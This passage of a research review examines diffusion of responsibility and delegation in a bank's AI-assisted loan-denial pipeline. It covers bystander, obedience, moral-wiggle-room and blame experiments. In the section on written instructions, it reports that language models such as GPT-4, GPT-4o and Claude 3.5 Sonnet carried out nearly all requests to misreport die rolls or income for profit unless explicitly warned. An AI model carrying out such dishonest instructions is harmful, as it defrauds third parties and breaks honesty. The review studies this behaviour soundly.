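All the women who thought nobody else was listening eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané suggested that listeners might share the responsibility, share the potential blame, or assume that somebody else was already helping. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first is about how responsible people feel. When asked afterwards, the women said they had been aware of the other listeners but had not been influenced by them. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so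 they were hardly indifferent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people act differently when they think others are listening, but only indirect evidence that they feel less responsible.

Having more listeners did not necessarily make the victim less likely to get help. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting the seizure and act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. Larger groups were mainly slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that by 45 seconds into the seizure, a single listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all.

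Later research found that the bystander effect depends on the situation. According to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, a meta-analysis found that the presence of others mattered less when the situation seemed dangerous, a perpetrator was present, or intervening was physically risky. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites what appears to be the same analysis to make the stronger claim that the effect "does not hold" in violent or dangerous emergencies. The weaker claim is safer, because the analysis itself describes the effect as "attenuated".

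*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that Philpot and colleagues later studied security camera footage of real public aggression in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents. Someone was also more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the seizure experiment, because the chance that somebody helps can rise while each person's chance of helping falls. If two bystanders each have a 50% chance of stepping in, the victim gets help 75% of the time. With ten bystanders at 25% each, the victim gets help 94% of the time.

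A wrong loan denial has none of the features that weakened the effect. Nobody is in visible danger, and checking a pay stub poses no physical risk to the approver. The approver also can't see whether the technology team tested the agent on fortnightly pay, much as the students couldn't hear one another. But the bank has given the approver a formal duty to check, which none of the students had. The experiment may therefore apply better to the technology team and the vendor, who could each look into a rise in complaints but may have no instruction to do so.

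### Measuring the sense of agency

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, their effects. Researchers can ask people how much control or responsibility they felt, but the answers may be unreliable because people know they ought to feel responsible for hurting someone and tend to overestimate their own control. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, add that the question is hard to answer when two people have acted together.

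Many researchers therefore use a second measure, called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap in milliseconds. People usually judge the gap to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Participants also have less opportunity to make themselves look good when they estimate a time.

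Researchers now dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments in which binding was just as strong without any intended action, and argues that people may judge two events to be closer in time because they believe one caused the other. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, describe an experiment in which participants also showed binding when they kept still and watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, which reports an earlier experiment, casts doubt on the theory that binding comes from the brain's predictions about its own movements, but leaves open whether binding contributes to the sense of agency.

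The two measures often give different results. Silver and colleagues cite studies in which they were weakly correlated or unrelated, and suggest that one reflects an immediate feeling and the other a considered judgement. For a loan approver, the considered judgement is more relevant. Binding is also impractical for studying loans, because a denial letter takes days and a change in agency no longer affects the estimate when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action.

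### A co-player who might act

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, tested whether people feel less control merely because someone else could have acted. Players watched a balloon inflate towards a pin and could press a button to stop it. They lost between 1 and 30 points if they stopped it, generally fewer the longer they waited, but between 80 and 99 if it burst. Each player had 30 rounds alone and 30 with a co-player, who could also stop the balloon and spare the player any loss. Players believed the co-player was another volunteer they had just met, but it was a computer program. After each round, they rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had over the number of points they lost.

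The analysis covered only rounds in which the player had stopped the balloon, so the player had the same control with or without the co-player. The 20 players, tested in a brain scanner, still rated their control about half a point lower when the co-player was present. They also reported less control after larger losses, but the co-player's presence lowered the ratings by about the same amount whatever the loss. If the players had been using the co-player as an excuse, the gap should have widened when they lost more. The result held when Beyer and colleagues added 19 people who had played outside the scanner.

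Beyer and colleagues think that wondering what the other player will do makes choosing harder, and that people interpret this difficulty as a lack of control. The precuneus, a brain region associated with thinking about other minds, was more active in the shared rounds, and its activity was higher when players reported less control. However, a statistical test did not show that this activity accounted for the co-player's effect on the ratings, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

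A change of half a point on an eight-point scale is small, and it did no visible harm. Balloons burst in about 6 of the 30 shared rounds and 10 of the 30 solo rounds, partly because the co-player stopped some balloons before they burst. Similarly, if a bank adds a second reviewer, each reviewer might feel slightly less in control, but fewer wrong denials might get through.

Acting with others doesn't always reduce a person's sense of agency. Silver and colleagues argue that the effect depends mainly on how much people cooperate. Partners who work towards a shared goal can feel more agency than they would alone, but those with unclear goals or little cooperation feel less. People in the loan pipeline probably feel less, because the vendor's engineers and the bank's approver never meet, and the vendor may not learn what happened to a particular application.

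### Giving orders, obeying them and passing them on

When one person orders another to act, the first makes the choice and the second carries it out. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, examined whether the person giving the order takes on the responsibility that the person obeying it loses. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the executor €0.05.

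In the first experiment, with 35 women in the analysis, the executor chose freely in 60 rounds while the commander watched. In another 60 rounds, the commander gave a spoken order that the executor had to obey, and both earned money for each shock. In the second experiment, with 31 women, the commander sent the orders by keyboard. The commander also sent instructions in the free-choice rounds, but the executor could ignore them.

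*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added people who only passed orders on. Its two studies analysed the behaviour of 38 and 48 people. As commanders, participants decided whether the victim would receive a shock and told an executor what to do. As intermediaries, they relayed the experimenter's orders. The executor was either a person or a simple robot that pressed the button. Participants in both the 2018 and 2022 experiments rated how responsible they had felt. Where the table gives two figures, they come from the two experiments in that year's paper.

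| What the participant did | Year | Average reported responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely and pressed the key | 2018 | 89% |
| Pressed the key after an instruction they could ignore | 2018 | 83% |
| Pressed the key under orders | 2018 | 41% and 37% |
| Gave an order that a person had to obey | 2018 | 82% and 90% |
| Gave an instruction that a person could ignore | 2018 | 42% |
| Gave an order to a person | 2022 | 81% and 76% |
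| Gave an order to a robot | 2022 | 82% and 86% |
| Relayed the experimenter's order to a person | 2022 | 56% and 56% |

Executors reported less than half as much responsibility when they had to obey, but commanders reported nearly as much as, or slightly more than, people who chose and acted for themselves. On these ratings, responsibility did not disappear when one person decided and another acted, and the commander's and obedient executor's ratings add up to more than 100%.

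The ratings from the keyboard experiment apply best to the loan. Executors who received an instruction but could ignore it still rated their responsibility at 83%. A human approver who is truly free to reject the AI agent's draft may feel similarly responsible. Commanders whose instructions the executor could ignore rated their own responsibility at only 42%. This suggests that the technology team and the vendor may feel less responsible because an approver can overrule their software, even if the approver rarely does. However, those commanders also earned nothing from the shocks, which may have lowered their ratings.

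If the hourly target leaves no time to open the file, the approver is closer to an intermediary. Intermediaries only passed on an order, yet they put their responsibility at 56%, though this was well below the commanders' figure. They could also refuse, and in each of the 2022 studies ten participants sometimes told the executor to spare the victim when the experimenter had ordered a shock. They knew what a shock felt like because they had received one while setting its strength. An approver who reads only the summary doesn't know that the denial is wrong, so they have no comparable reason to refuse.

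The intentional binding results were less encouraging than the ratings. Executors in the spoken-order experiment judged the gap before the tone to be 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed, which suggests that orders weakened their sense of agency. The keyboard experiment found a similar difference. But commanders' estimates were almost the same when they gave the order (477 milliseconds) as when they merely watched (475). Caspar and colleagues concluded that neither party felt full agency when one person ordered another to act.

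That conclusion is weaker for the commanders than for the executors. In the spoken-order experiment, the commanders judged the delay after someone else's key press. In the keyboard experiment, they judged the delay after their own, but that delay included the executor's response time, so it was longer and varied more. The 2022 comparison also found no difference in binding between commanders and intermediaries, but it used estimates from only 28 of the 48 participants. Given the doubts about what binding measures, the commanders' high ratings are at least as good a guide to how responsible they felt as binding is.

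### Computer and robot partners

The 2022 experiments by Caspar and colleagues give little evidence that people feel less responsible when a machine carries out their decision. In one, commanders felt equally responsible whether a person or a robot pressed the button that shocked the victim. In the other, they felt more responsible with the robot, and their brains also responded more strongly to the shock. A possible reason is that commanders could share responsibility with a person who obeyed the order, but not with a simple robot.

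However, the robot had no say in the decision. In the loan pipeline, the software proposes the denial and a person carries it out. Studies in which the machine contributes to the choice or controls the action have had mixed results.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews several experiments on how responsible people feel when they share a decision. In a flight simulator, people felt that they had contributed less to avoiding a collision as the autopilot took over more of the task. In another experiment, participants moved a dot on a screen using a program that ignored only their wrong commands. When a delay made the game very hard, this help increased their sense of agency. People may feel more in control when a machine helps them do what they were trying to do. An agent that flagged the fortnightly pay stub might therefore affect the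 approver differently from one that delivered a finished denial.

Woolford and Suzuki let people feel a partner's movements directly. Their 46 students held motorised arms that controlled a cursor, which they used to press one of two virtual buttons. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes they shared the cursor with another student or a computer. The computer picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it without changing course. On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated their sense of agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer.

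The students' low ratings of their own agency with the computer were accurate, because they had lost most of their control. Yet binding showed no overall difference between the three conditions, despite the very large drop in reported agency between working alone and working with the computer. Woolford and Suzuki take this as further evidence that binding depends on how predictably an action leads to its effect. Within the human pairs, students who reported more agency did show stronger binding and tended to lead the movement, so binding may indicate who leads in a pair.

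The experiment closest to an approver's work is *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), in which military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets reported less responsibility when an AI system supported them, but an implicit measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. The drop in reported responsibility is more relevant to a bank because the cadets, like the approver, kept the final decision. But no one could be hurt in the simulated battle, and cadets train in an organisation with a strong chain of command.

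Most of this research measures control over movements and their effects. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that it has neglected a third kind of agency, the experience of originating a decision and committing to it. A loan approver who clicks "deny" controls the click and can predict that a letter will follow, so they might rate their control highly and still feel that the AI agent decided. A study of loan officers would need to ask both how much control they felt and whether they felt the decision was theirs.

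### Felt responsibility and conduct

A person who feels less responsible does not necessarily behave worse. The 2018 experiments recorded how many shocks, out of 60, each woman chose to give. In the experiment with spoken orders, women chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors (31.6 against 29.2), but in the one where they used the keyboard, they chose fewer as commanders (31.3 against 36.3). Yet commanders and free executors reported similar levels of responsibility in both experiments.

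Caspar and colleagues suspect that the difference came from what the victim knew. With spoken orders, the victim always knew who had made the decision, but with the keyboard she couldn't tell whether the executor had followed or ignored an instruction, so executors could let her blame the commander. If correct, this explanation would matter to any organisation that issues decisions without saying who made them, but Caspar and colleagues proposed it after seeing the data. To test it, researchers would have to change only what the victim knows.

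Feeling more responsible does not necessarily change what people do. In one of the 2022 studies, commanders reported feeling ten points more responsible with a robot than with a person, but they ordered almost exactly the same number of shocks, about 22.5 out of 60 in each case.

In other settings, distance from a harmful act can greatly change how people behave. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to punish a stranger with apparently severe shocks. Obedience rose from 65% to 92.5% when someone else physically delivered the shocks. However, Milgram's participants faced insistent pressure from an authority, which a bank's software does not apply, although a manager's target might. More recent experiments on cheating through machines also test conduct directly.

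For the approver, the most likely harm is a missed error. Pagliari and colleagues cite studies that link a weaker sense of agency to poorer monitoring of the results of one's actions, and one in which drivers using cruise control braked later in an emergency. An approver who feels that the decision belongs to the software may likewise pay less attention to the income figure. But a lack of checking could also cause the weaker sense of agency, since someone who has had no time to check a file has good reason to feel less in control of it.

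The experiments are also much shorter than the job. The women who pressed shock keys made a few hundred choices in one laboratory visit, while an approver working at twenty files an hour makes that many in two days and may continue for years. Approvers might feel less responsible as the work becomes routine, or they might suddenly feel responsible again after one denied applicant complains. A bank could learn more by planting a few files with known errors among the real ones, recording whether approvers open the pay stub, and asking them afterwards whose decision it was.

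## Experiments on whether people act worse when they delegate

Economists study selfishness by giving people real money and a chance to take more at someone else's expense. They can hide the link between a choice and its result without changing the payoffs. If people then behave worse, some of their earlier generosity came from not wanting to look selfish to themselves or others. Economists call a situation that hides the link in this way "moral wiggle room".

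### Choosing not to know

The term "moral wiggle room" comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). In the basic game, the decider could take $6 and leave an anonymous recipient $1, or choose $5 each. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of deciders chose the equal split.

In another version, deciders still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves but didn't know what the recipient would get. There was a 50% chance that the recipient's payoffs were the same as before and a 50% chance that they were swapped, which made $6 the better choice for both people. Deciders could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Of the deciders who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 25% took the $6.

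About 38% of all deciders took the extra dollar without looking at how it would affect the recipient. In the basic game, where deciders knew that taking it would cost the recipient $4, 26% took it. Some of those who didn't look would probably have split the money equally if they had seen the payoffs.

The harm came from not clicking, because when the decider stays ignorant, both options pay the recipient $3 on average, and taking the $6 is no worse for the recipient than taking the $5. A decider who clicks and then always chooses the better option for the recipient guarantees the recipient $5 and gives up 50 cents on average. Spiekermann argues that people are obliged to look for evidence when it is easy to get and would help them act better. A human approver who denies a loan on the summary alone is in a similar position, except that opening the pay stub takes time. The law sometimes treats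 such wilful blindness as knowledge.

Some of the deciders may have been sincere. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Such people aren't using ignorance to hide their selfishness, but the recipient is no better off.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that 45% of 3,332 participants across 14 published studies avoided the information. The figure ranged from 16% to 73%, and some later experiments found no effect. Time pressure makes people more likely to stay ignorant, so an hourly target may make an approver more likely to avoid information.

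The default also affects how many people stay ignorant. Fewer did when they had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. A bank could apply this by showing the pay stub beside the summary instead of behind a link. Grossman and Hua add that inattention may account for a sizeable part of the ignorance, so someone who doesn't click is not necessarily looking for an excuse.

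### Hiring an agent to be selfish

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants called principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. An earlier version, *Self-interest through agency* (2007), argues that principals can have a reason to hire agents regardless of the agents' skill, because hiring them allows principals to get a selfish outcome without openly behaving selfishly.

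*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that principals tended to choose the agents who would give the recipient least. A principal could therefore keep nearly all the money without deciding to give the recipient nothing. Similarly, a bank that renews its contract each year with whichever vendor's model produces the fewest defaults may end up with a model that rejects most people with short credit histories, although nobody at the bank decided to reject them.

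However, the result seems to depend on whether principals have to use an agent. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could delegate the decision or make it themselves. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. This may be because people who are comfortable being selfish don't need an agent to do it for them.

### Groups in which no one's choice is decisive

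Sharing a decision can give people an excuse even when they all know the consequences. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) showed students in Bonn a video of how mice die in a gas chamber, then offered them €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy mouse. Of the 124 students who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

Another 128 students decided in groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Each student who agreed to the killing received €10, but a single agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups, 58.6% took the money. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved some. The students learned this only afterwards.)

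Falk and colleagues explain the difference by how likely each student thought their own choice was to matter. Let p be a student's estimate of the chance that the other seven all refuse, and let c be how much the deaths trouble that student, in multiples of the €10 payment. Taking the money gains the student 1, but with probability p it causes deaths that would not otherwise have happened, so the expected loss is pc. A student who cares only about consequences takes the money if c is no more than 1/p.

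A student deciding alone has a p of 1 and agrees only if the death troubles them no more than losing €10 would. The median estimate of p in the groups was about 10%, and at that level a student would agree even if the deaths troubled them as much as losing €100 would. Students with lower estimates were indeed more likely to take the money. They gave their estimates straight after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. However, in a later version, uninvolved observers made predictions much like those of the participants. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the students would have refused whatever their estimate of p.

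All the mice died in all 16 groups, compared with 46% when students decided alone. Most of that increase comes from the rule that a group's mice survived only if all eight students refused to kill them, rather than from any change in the students. If each student has a 54% chance of refusing, as when deciding alone, the chance that all eight refuse is only 0.7%. Similarly, a pipeline in which any of eight checks can deny a loan could turn away nearly every applicant, even if nobody applied a stricter standard than they would alone.

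As in the clemency case, nobody could guarantee the better outcome alone, so nobody was responsible for the deaths by the strict counterfactual standard, although everyone who took the money was responsible by the "seeing to it" standard. The experiment suggests that many people use something like the counterfactual standard to excuse themselves when €10 is at stake.

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for the participant and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. People again chose more selfishly in groups. Those in groups became more selfish when they faced the choice a second time, but those deciding alone did not. In a version where people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the money after learning that an earlier participant had already taken it. These results matter for a pipeline that handles similar files every day, because its staff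 have time to learn how often their care makes a difference.

People can also act more selfishly when they decide together, even if any one of them could prevent the harm. *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) used payoffs like those in the basic game, but the other player first had to trust the decider. Only 1 of 16 people who decided alone chose selfishly. When two people decided and either could secure the equal split, 9 of 20 chose selfishly. A player left with the smallest payoff would know that both had been selfish, so the deciders could share the blame but could not conceal their choices. The samples were small, and when participants played again in different roles, the gap narrowed to 3 of 16 against 9 of 20.

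### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked whether software makes cheating easier. American participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

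In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a program could choose whether to use it. The results were very similar. The second study's figures for the programs cover only the people who used them.

| Who reported | What participants chose | Honest participants | Honest if they chose at random |
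|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | A number after each roll | 95% | Almost none |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% | Almost none |
| A program using training data | One of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% | 33% |
| A program with a goal | One of seven dial settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 14% |

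Köbis and colleagues think vagueness explains much of this pattern. People avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone using the dial only has to express an interest in profit and can leave the method to the program. In the loan example, a manager who would never write "deny people with short credit histories" might be comfortable telling an agent to minimise defaults.

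Participants probably knew what the program would do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict this from each set of training examples, the most common answers were correct. If so, participants could use the vagueness as an excuse while having little doubt about the result.

The dial's very low honesty rate should be interpreted cautiously because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit, perhaps for about 4 cents, counted as a partial cheat. Honesty was no more common than it would have been if everyone had set the dial at random, but people's choices were not random. Random settings would have put one person in seven at maximum profit, whereas *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release about the research, puts the share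 who cheated fully at between a third and a half. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. The dial therefore encouraged cheating, but the fall from 95% to 15% probably exaggerates how much.

Vagueness also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop Köbis and colleagues had not expected. One possible reason is that a single instruction covered all ten rolls, so participants made one dishonest decision instead of several. Another is that a program reported the rolls for them.

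Participants may also have reasonably assumed that the experimenters didn't mind cheating, because two of the interfaces offered an option for it. One had a ready-made set of all sixes, and the other had a setting called "maximize profit". Participants who reported the rolls themselves had to think of lying on their own. Changing the labels on the dial made little difference, but the new labels still included a setting that fully prioritised profit. A better test would give the same menu to people who then had to enter the false numbers themselves. If they cheated as often as people using the program, the cause would be the menu rather than delegation.

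Köbis and colleagues also asked participants in the first study how guilty and responsible they felt. Across the four main studies, their measures of moral emotions showed no clear pattern. The experiments are strong evidence that the interface changes what people do, but they don't show that people cheated because they felt less responsible.

### Written instructions to people and machines

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, knowing that either might report the rolls for them. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. Vagueness does not easily explain this result, since participants could have written only "get me a good result". Having to write a sentence may have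 made them think about what they wanted. They may also have understated how much cheating they asked for, because independent readers judged 40% of the instructions dishonest.

The participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. A fourth study found a small difference in a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. In the press release, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Her explanation fits the comparison between using a program and reporting in person, but a human agent seems to provide nearly as much distance.

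Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only 42% of requests for full cheating in the die game and 26% in the tax game, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. In a further test of the die game with no added warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

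Adding a warning reduced the models' cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded well to every warning, while the three newer ones mostly kept cheating unless they received that ban.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates don't show how a bank's agent would respond in late 2026. The findings about people should last longer, because the programs in the first two studies weren't language models, and in the later studies people wrote their instructions before any model acted on them.

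Köbis and colleagues found that human agents and GPT-4 were equally likely to refuse completely in the tax game, each declaring the full income in 35% of cases where the writer wanted to declare nothing. But human agents compromised more often, declaring part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with only 4% for GPT-4. An organisation that replaces staff with software may therefore lose some quiet resistance as well as some open refusals. A bank clerk told to reject borderline applicants might still let the most deserving ones through, while software that followed the instruction exactly would reject them all.

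Delegating to software can also make people behave better. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group must contribute enough money to avoid a loss that would affect them all. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperative behaviour when people delegated their choices to artificial agents. An agent that will carry out a plan whatever happens could help people who want to cooperate as well as people who want to cheat.

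### Using deniability and seeking it

Deliberate deniability involves seeking out an excuse, rather than just using one that is available. Köbis and colleagues tested part of this difference in their second study. They predicted that more people would delegate the reporting when the interface was vague, but about half did so with each interface (104 of 195 with rules, 103 of 201 with training data and 99 of 200 with the dial). Those who chose to use the dial were also about as honest as those who had to use it in the first study, so it did not attract an unusually dishonest group.

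After the written-instruction studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. With so little money at stake, many may have found it easier to report ten numbers than to instruct somebody else. A manager who stood to earn a large bonus might place more value on the deniability that delegating provides.

Other experiments provide some evidence that people seek excuses. Grossman and Hua cite studies in which people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. They also report that people who were uninformed by default readily sought information when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, which suggests that ignorance had appealed to them partly as an excuse.

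In another version of Regner's game, participants who took too long lost their turn, and a computer then picked the fair or the selfish result at random. Four of 24 people ran out of time, none of them in the first four seconds, and six did in the second round. Regner interprets this as participants letting the computer do what they didn't want to do themselves, though some may just have been slow. An earlier study he cites used a similar time limit and found no effect on whether people repaid another player's trust.

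In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how human and machine agents had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. They seemed to be seeking profit more than deniability, since someone who chooses an agent after seeing its record of false reports can hardly claim ignorance.

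In all of these experiments, the researchers designed the button, the groups or the dial, and participants decided only whether and how to use them. Even in the second die-roll study, each person saw only one interface. A more direct test would let participants choose between the rules and the dial, with the same range of payoffs, to find out whether people who intend to cheat prefer the dial. It would also help to make some participants explain their instructions to an auditor afterwards.

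Most of these participants were anonymous, so the excuse was largely for their own benefit. An organisation that arranges deniability has to convince other people, who may still punish someone for delegating. Using software can make them harder to convince because, as Köbis and colleagues point out, delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager who hints to a colleague over lunch leaves no record, but one who sets an agent to "maximize profit" may leave a log with the time and a user name.

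## Experiments on whom observers and participants blame

A manager who leaves a harmful decision to others escapes blame only if other people accept the excuse. By the strict counterfactual standard, they should reject it if the manager could have prevented the harm alone. Economists have tested which standard people use by letting them take money from those they hold responsible. Punishing usually costs the punisher money too, so it may be a more sincere measure of assigned responsibility than a survey answer.

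### Passing an unfair choice to another person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four, and each group had 20 points to divide, worth about $2.40 each. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and left two recipients with 1 point each. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the recipients could spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

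When A chose the unfair split, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose the same split, recipients took an average of 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. A could have guaranteed a fair split in both cases, but recipients mostly punished whoever made the final choice.

A had a partial excuse, because B might have chosen fairly, as 60% of the Bs who received the choice did. Bartling and Fischbacher account for this by measuring each player's responsibility by how much their move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. Based on the frequencies in the experiment, the chance of an unfair split was 39% before anyone moved, 40% once A had delegated and 100% once B had chosen it. A therefore caused about 1 point of the 61-point rise, or 2%.

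Recipients punished A more than the responsibility measure predicted, taking 25% of the points they deducted from the pair from A. In a version where A could only be fair or delegate, A's share of responsibility was 29% by the same measure, but A received 35% of the punishment. The measure still predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

The experiment also provides evidence that A players delegated to avoid punishment. When nobody could punish them, 17% delegated, but 56% did when recipients could. On average, delegating left A with 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When 96 other students played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and recipients continued to spare A. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and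 colleagues, people did not seek out the vaguer way of instructing a program, but they faced no threat of punishment.

The option to delegate mainly changed who was punished for unfair splits, and recipients lost little from it. When punishment was possible, 61% of groups ended with a fair split if A could delegate, compared with 63% if A could not.

Some businesses openly sell this service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to troubled companies. It advertises that an interim executive can make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that permanent leaders take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

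### Intermediaries with little or no power

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, B could choose a fair split, but many people who carry out decisions don't have that freedom. Oexl and Zachary Grossman gave the first player the same kind of choice over $20, but if the first player delegated, the second could only decide which of two recipients got $2 and which got nothing. The first two players kept $9 each. In another version, the second player pressed a button that made a computer pick between those two splits. In both versions, delegating guaranteed an unfair result, and the recipients knew it.

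The table gives average deductions after unfair outcomes, in points for Bartling and Fischbacher and in dollars for Oexl. A recipient could deduct at most 7 in each case.

| What delegation meant | From the first player: chose directly | From the first player: delegated | From the second player: first player chose | From the second player: after delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player could be fair or unfair (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 3.96 |
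| A computerised die decided (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Second player chose which recipient got nothing (Oexl) | 2.58 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 1.72 |
| Second player pressed a button (Oexl) | 2.17 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

Delegating to someone with no power to be fair still cut the first player's punishment by about a quarter. The evidence is weaker for the version in which the second player only pressed a button, because only 32 recipients judged it and one of two statistical tests did not confirm the drop. Second players were also punished more when they had to choose a victim, but hardly more when they only pressed the button. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure can't explain the extra punishment for choosing a victim, because the second player could not make an unfair outcome more likely when it was already certain.

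Recipients seem to punish whoever has a real choice, which would explain the large shift in the first row. They also seem to go easier on people who stay at a distance from the harm, even if nobody else could have prevented it.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, also found that people were punished less for a selfish choice when they acted through an intermediary. A first player could either divide $10 with a recipient or sell the right to divide it to a second player, who already had $5 and could not refuse. An onlooker could then reduce the first player's earnings. Onlookers took away an average of $5.22 when the first player kept all $10, and $4.30 when the first player sold the right for $10, which also left the recipient with nothing.

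The discount was smaller than in Oexl's experiment, and it was absent when the first player made only $7 (punishments of $2.03 and $2.02). It also did not reliably appear in a version that involved a third party taking money. But Coffman found that people reward charitable giving less when an intermediary is involved, which suggests that distance weakens credit as well as blame.

An intermediary can also increase punishment for an unfair decision. Garofalo et al. studied spokespeople who announced someone else's unfair decision and found that recipients punished both the decider and the spokesperson more. A bank that has a junior employee sign letters about decisions made elsewhere can't count on the employee to deflect anger from the people who made them.

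Some people don't delegate even when it would protect them. In the version where the second player chose a victim, a third of Oexl's first players picked an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have cost them less. Among the few whom Oexl asked, those who expected to save more by delegating were no more likely to do it. Oexl suggests that people may feel it is wrong to have someone else do their dirty work. Software might remove that scruple, since a manager can give the task to a program instead of a colleague.

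### Machines as delegates and advisers

Bartling and Fischbacher's die, a very simple machine, protected A from punishment less than a person did. They set its chance of an unfair split at 40%, the same as the share of B players who chose one. But when A used the die, recipients had no other person to blame, and they took 2.98 points from A, compared with 1.31 when A relied on B.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found the reverse in a laboratory experiment, where deciders avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The two results can be partly reconciled. Nobody expects a die to decide well, so leaving a fair choice to one looks irresponsible, while leaving a task to a capable program can look sensible. Onlookers may also resent a decider who involves another person in causing harm, as Oexl notes, and using a machine avoids that.

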